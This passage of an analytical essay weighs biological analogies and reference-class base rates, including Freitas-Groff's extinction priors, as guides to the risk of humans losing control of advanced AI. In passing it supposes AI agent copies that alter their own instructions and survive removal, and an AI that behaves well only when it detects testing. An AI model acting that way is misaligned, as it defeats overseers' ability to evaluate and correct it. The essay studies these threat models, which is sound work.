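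People use AI very differently now. Millions of unrelated people use the same few models, so families differ little in ways that selection could act on. Companies also replace those models many times in one human generation. Rainey's suggestion about businesses is easier to imagine. If a company stored its routines and accumulated knowledge in an AI system, its owners could copy the system into new companies, which would recruit their own staff. Competition would favour the combinations that reproduced best, and companies might keep employees only if they complied with the AI's routines.

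Hochberg says that such a transition would not necessarily be threatening, since earlier ones produced more complex and stable forms of life. But Rainey thinks humans could end up essential but subordinate, like mitochondria, which lost most of their genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Having built the AI would not protect people from this, so a stable combination could still be bad for the people in it.

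Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what else such a combination would need to count as a single mind. But a merged unit could leave people worse off whether or not it was a single mind.

### Mutualism and indifference

Most species neither control nor conquer each other. In mutualism, both sides benefit. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues (2015) watched Ethiopian wolves hunting rodents among herds of gelada monkeys. The wolves succeeded in 67 per cent of attempts among the geladas, compared with 25 per cent elsewhere. They hardly ever attacked the young monkeys, although these would have been easy to catch. Humans and honeybees also benefit each other, despite the difference in intelligence.

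Humans might have something to offer a much more capable AI system. The researcher Katja Grace argues in her 2023 essay *We Don't Trade With Ants* that ants could do useful jobs for people, such as cleaning narrow pipes, and that the main obstacle is that people can't tell them what to do or agree on a price with them. AI systems can already talk to people, so this obstacle would not prevent trade between them. Her argument is a good reason to doubt that a large gap in intelligence rules out trade, but it does not show that human work would stay worth buying.

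Working horses lost their value to people within a few decades. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960, because tractors and lorries could do their work more cheaply. The horses could still do the same work, and nobody needed to be hostile to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that coexistence between humans and AI may be fragile if it depends on incentives and abilities staying as they are.

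An AI system might also take no interest in people, which is how people treat most species. Indifference is safe only when the two sides do not need the same things. Few people have ever thought about plankton, and this has not harmed most plankton. But people who clear a forest for farmland kill most of the beetles that live there, though they usually have nothing against them.

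## Can a probability for advanced AI be drawn from these cases?

An estimate of the risk from advanced AI depends heavily on whether it is based on domesticated animals, released toads, resistant bacteria or the species that humans have wiped out.

### One event in many classes

The logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, and an outcome may be common in one class and rare in another. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, belongs to both groups, so the two figures support opposite conclusions about whether he should go, even though both could be correct.

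In the twentieth century the philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed this as the problem of the reference class. He recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that might be English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira, if there were reliable statistics on them. But adding more of Smith's properties leaves fewer people to count, until the class contains only Smith. With AI, the cases run out almost at once, because the class of AI systems far more capable than people has no members yet.

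Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that treating a probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency doesn't avoid the problem, because the other main accounts of probability face a version of it. His solution is to treat every probability as conditional. Smith then has one probability of recovery given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, but none apart from such conditions. That removes a philosophical puzzle, but Smith still has to choose which probability to use when deciding whether to sail. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly concludes that the real difficulty is knowing which objective facts should constrain a person's degree of belief.

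*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem across a large set of predictions, although they cannot solve it for any one of them. An insurer with a million customers can try different ways of grouping them and keep the one that predicts claims best. Nobody can do this for the first AI system that greatly surpasses people, because its arrival is a single event.

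### An attempt to count

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff tried anyway to derive priors for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) from reference classes. He knew of no earlier attempt. He collected six kinds of comparison and used five to estimate the chance of human extinction. The averages below are for the first 50 years after such a system appears.

| Class | What he counted | Average chance of extinction |
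|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Species that died out because humans or other mammals arrived | 6.7% |
| Earlier technologies | Inventions that could once have seemed a threat to survival | 3.9% |
| Product defects | Mainly recalls of cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Recorded incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% |
| Other extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovae, biological attacks and others | 0.005% |

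The sixth class, governments and companies, served only to estimate how much of the world's resources AI might control.

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to newly capable species, then to other extinction threats, and much less to the rest. His estimate of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. He estimated AI's share of the resources humans now control at 5 to 60 per cent. He concluded that the risk of extinction is too large to dismiss as far-fetched, but that most of the classes do not support a chance above 50 per cent.

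Much of the range for extinction comes from the choice between two kinds of average. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean of his 50-year estimates is 3.75 per cent, while the geometric mean is 0.032 per cent. The geometric mean multiplies the estimates together and takes a root, so very small estimates pull it down much more. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10 per cent and 0.001 per cent is about 5 per cent, but the geometric mean is about 0.1 per cent. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaced zeros with the next lowest value.

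The arithmetic mean is the natural choice for someone who thinks one of the classes is right but doesn't know which. The geometric mean makes more sense if each class is a noisy measurement of the same quantity. Past extinctions and car recalls do not look like measurements of the same quantity, which is a reason to prefer the arithmetic mean here.

The estimate from earlier technologies depends on how one divides up history. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the formula that Freitas-Groff uses gives the next invention a chance of

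1/(2*n* + 2)

of causing extinction within ten years. Ten broad kinds of threatening invention make this 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent. Counting about 90 separate inventions instead lowers it to about 0.5 per cent. He suggests treating such figures as an upper bound, because the formula ignores all other evidence, including the fact that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

He calls the whole exercise rough and non-academic, says it needed many subjective decisions, and does not recommend treating his priors as final. The results are rough in places. The average for newly capable species, for instance, is 8.2 per cent in his detailed discussion but 6.7 per cent in his summary.

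### What happened to the megafauna

His clearest example uses the megafauna, large animals such as mammoths and giant ground sloths. About half of these species died out soon after humans arrived, between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BCE. Someone who thought people would be in the same position with AI as mammoths were with people might therefore start with a 50 per cent chance of human extinction.

Freitas-Groff thinks that humans may be exceptional. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans, and he knows of no other that has driven a species to extinction. Averaging the 50 per cent over all eight gives 6.25 per cent, and averaging it over about 450 species of primate gives 0.11 per cent. He also repeats the calculation with genera, which are groups of closely related species.

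| Averaged over | Share of megafauna species lost | Share of megafauna genera lost |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 50% | 67% |
| Great apes | 6.25% (8 species) | 16.8% (4 genera) |
| Primates | 0.11% (450 species) | 0.93% (72 genera) |

All six figures describe the same extinctions, yet the largest is about 600 times the smallest.

The appropriate figure depends on why humans were so destructive. If any animal that becomes unusually intelligent is a fair comparison, the other apes belong in the average. But if humans caused extinctions because they combined intelligence with language and shared knowledge, orangutans are weak evidence about AI systems that have learned from a vast body of human writing. The second species argument has the same weakness, since humans are its only example of a species that became dominant in this way. One could also choose a much more alarming class, the other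 human species that were alive when modern humans appeared. All of them, including Neanderthals, have since died out, although some interbred with modern humans first.

The share of species that died out can also differ from any one species' chance of extinction. About half of the megafauna species died out, and the largest and slowest-breeding fared worst. Humans breed slowly too, but they number more than eight billion and live on every continent. Researchers still disagree about how much a changing climate contributed to the extinctions.

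Humans took thousands of years to cause these extinctions, so Freitas-Groff also adjusted his estimate for speed. He gave half the weight to the assumption that AI would be equally slow, which makes the chance over 50 years practically zero. He gave the other half to the assumption that the pace depends on the amount of computation, in which case AI could do in 50 years what took humans millennia. This weighting reduces the estimate from 6.25 per cent to about 3.1 per cent.

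His figures for introduced mammals are lower. Using a 2004 study of island birds by Tim Blackburn and colleagues, he estimated that each predatory mammal brought to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by 0.58 percentage points. At that rate, an island with 100 bird species would lose about one species for every two predators introduced. Introduced herbivores did not raise the chance. Goats can still harm islands, but the result fits the history of pest control, in which an animal's diet was the best guide to the damage it did.

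### Changing the weights

The same method can combine the main records of human control over living things. If *pᵢ* is the chance of a bad outcome in record *i* and *wᵢ* is the weight that a person gives to that record, the mixed prior is

*P* = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of losing control permanently is 2 per cent if AI resembles domestication, 10 per cent if it resembles the release of a species, and 60 per cent if it resembles antibiotic resistance.

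| Weight on domestication | Weight on releases | Weight on resistance | Mixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 10.2% |
| One third | One third | One third | 24% |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 39.2% |

Two people could agree about everything that happened to dogs, toads and bacteria and still hold priors that differ by a factor of four, because they weight the cases differently. More precise biology would do very little to narrow the gap. Doubling the figure for domestication from 2 to 4 per cent adds 1.2 percentage points to the first row, whereas moving ten points of weight from domestication to resistance adds 5.8.

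Evidence about AI can change the weights. Suppose someone begins with equal weights, and researchers then observe something three times as likely if AI resembles resistance as if it resembles either of the other cases. For instance, they might find that the copies of an agent that had changed their own instructions kept surviving attempts to remove them. The weight on resistance then rises to 60 per cent, the other two weights fall to 20 per cent each, and the mixed prior rises from 24 to 38.4 per cent.

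The formula also requires every *p* to be the chance of the same event, but the biological records cover different events. When domestication fails, an animal usually stays wild. When an antibiotic fails, a patient may die, but doctors can often try another drug. None of these failures ended with humanity losing control of its future, so anyone estimating the chance of a catastrophe has to multiply the prior by the chance that losing control of AI would lead to one. The biological cases don't show what that second chance is. If it were 1 in 100, the 24 per cent prior would become 0.24 per cent, and if it were 1 in 2, the prior would become 12 per cent.

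### Cases missing from the record

People also remember disasters better than other outcomes. Most species released to control pests died out or made little difference, but when residents of north Queensland were asked for an example, most named the cane toad. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 releases were disasters, and that people remember nine of the disasters and 50 of the other releases. Disasters then make up about 15 per cent of the releases they remember, although only 1 per cent of all releases were disasters.

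With domestication, the bias probably runs the other way, towards successes. Successful attempts left farm animals all over the world, while failed ones may have left only a few bones that look like the remains of a hunt. If people had tried to domesticate 100 species and succeeded with 14, archaeologists who could identify only six of the failures would find 14 successes in 20 attempts, or 70 per cent. Diamond avoided this bias by counting every candidate species, but his count includes animals that people may never have tried to domesticate.

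Records can also omit harm. A release looks harmless if nobody studied the native insects it affected. A database may therefore understate the damage even while popular memory exaggerates it, and the two errors don't necessarily cancel out.

The record of threats to human survival has a further problem, because nobody would be here to study it if one had caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff notes that this could make long-standing natural dangers look smaller than they are. He thinks it matters less for recent dangers such as nuclear war, which have not existed long enough to have much effect on who survives to study the record.

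### Base rates and "reference class tennis"

The case for using base rates despite all this comes mainly from research on how people make forecasts. In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management researcher Dan Lovallo described a team writing a school curriculum, of which Kahneman was a member. The team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Another member, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40 per cent of similar teams had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. His own forecast a few minutes earlier had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team finished after eight years.

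Kahneman and Lovallo distinguished the inside view, a forecast based on the details of a plan, from the outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases. They thought the outside view was much more likely to be realistic if people used both with equal skill. Freitas-Groff adds, citing Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it. He also sees base rates as a way to test theories. For example, instrumental convergence implies that other intelligent animals should seek resources too.

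The curriculum expert had an obvious reference class and could roughly remember how its members had done. With AI, each side can answer the other's reference class with one of its own, which critics call reference class tennis. Yudkowsky has complained that people also use the outside view to end discussions, by dismissing any objection as the kind of inside-view reasoning that base rates should replace.

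Freitas-Groff replies that reference classes are only a starting point for discussion. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of results still indicates a reasonable range. Here that range is very wide, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Suppose that one person starts at the low end and another at the high end, and both then see evidence that is 100 times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. The first should now put the chance of extinction at about 1 per cent, and the second at about 95 per cent.

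His other reply is more convincing. Even when classes disagree, one can see which of them a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. His own high figures come largely from the effect of humans on other animals, so anyone with a similar view should be ready to explain why that comparison deserves so much weight.

### Do analogies mislead?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett wants people to largely stop relying on analogies in arguments about AI risk. He accepts that an analogy can explain an idea, but thinks that audiences mistake it for evidence and that speakers pick whichever one creates the right mood. He cites a researcher who compared training AI with raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming at first but could attack its owner as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that a carefully raised animal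 can turn on its owner, but it does not show that AI probably will.

Barnett also finds that people object more when he compares AI with domestic animals than he thinks they would if he compared it with aliens, which nobody has met. One person replied that comparing AI with aliens is safer because it makes clear how little people know, while comparing it with a familiar animal encourages false confidence. Barnett answered that "alien" usually brings to mind something quite specific, such as the ruthless invaders in films.

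Several people defended analogies, arguing that they expose a speaker's assumptions. Barnett had said he expected AI systems to enter society gradually, learn human concepts and take on human roles. A critic pointed out that this makes them sound like children, and that an open comparison with children would have been easier to challenge. Barnett said he had meant the passage as a picture, not as an argument. Another critic noted that extrapolating from present trends also depends on informal comparisons. It treats today's language models as the reference class, and future systems may differ from them too.

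Barnett is right that people choose analogies selectively, and the lion cub is a good example. Giving up analogies would not solve this, because people would keep making the comparisons without stating them. It would be more useful to compare AI with both the retriever and the chimpanzee and ask why the two animals turned out differently.

David Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* criticises comparisons between AI and dangerous pathogens on narrower grounds. Pathogens attack bodies, which have evolved defences and which scientists have studied intensively, whereas AI could also attack computers, economies and political systems. Health services have long experience of controlling outbreaks, and countries have banned biological weapons. There are established rules for reporting diseases and handling dangerous microbes, but Manheim found no comparable system for AI. The gaps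 in rules and experience could narrow as governments act, but AI will probably still be able to attack more kinds of targets than pathogens can.

Readers objected that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and that immunologists still cannot answer many basic practical questions. More importantly, one critic objected that whether a difference matters depends on the claim being made. Two people may have nearly identical hearts and quite different tastes in films, so asking whether they are alike overall is meaningless. Manheim suggested that adding "often" to his title might be enough if the worry was that people would cite it misleadingly. He accepts some specific comparisons, for example that AI progress is exponential, like the spread of COVID-19, and so requires early action. But he rejects the general claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens.

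His contrasts therefore weaken some uses of the medical record more than others. They are good reasons not to assume that a system of disease control would work for AI, but they have little bearing on whether removing some copies of a program would favour the copies that are hardest to find.

### Testing the mechanism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, philosophers have found no acceptable general rule for telling good analogies from bad ones. Counting similarities does not work. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so they might also live on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but it was more likely to support microbes then because cold makes life harder.

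*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same relations hold among different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. A computer program can therefore be analogous to a bacterium without resembling one.

The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a test with two conditions. In the familiar case, the features shared with the new case must have a clear connection to the outcome being predicted. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would break it. The connection is often a causal mechanism but can also be a strong statistical pattern. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and suggested that metal points would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no mechanism linking the twelve properties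 to this attraction.

Antibiotic resistance easily meets Bartha's first condition, because biologists understand well how incomplete treatment favours resistant bacteria. Whether it meets the second depends on the AI system, and no known population of AI systems outside human control has all the features that resistance requires.

Domestication meets the first condition too, and developers' choices could affect AI as breeders' choices affect animals. The critical difference would arise if an AI system recognised when developers were testing it and behaved well only then, since a fox cub offered food does not know that its response will decide whether it breeds. The comparison with the cane toad fails for AI models that people still have to run, because the toad spread by feeding itself and reproducing without help.

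The megafauna case meets the first condition less well. Freitas-Groff recognises that AI might not harm people through hunting or disease, but he treats both as examples of a species expanding without regard for its neighbours. Humans showed no more regard for mice than for mammoths, yet only the mammoths died out, so lack of regard cannot explain the difference. Body size and slow breeding explain much more of it, but it is unclear whether either would matter in a conflict with AI.

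Even an analogy that passes the test may not yield a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes showing that a conclusion has some degree of probability from showing that it is plausible enough to investigate. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, similarly separates analogies used to make predictions from those used to develop concepts. The comparison with antibiotics gives engineers good reason to measure how much copies of an AI agent vary and how many a clean-up would miss. Any probability would have to come from those measurements, because the rate at which bacteria became resistant to penicillin depended on features of bacteria and hospitals that AI does not share.
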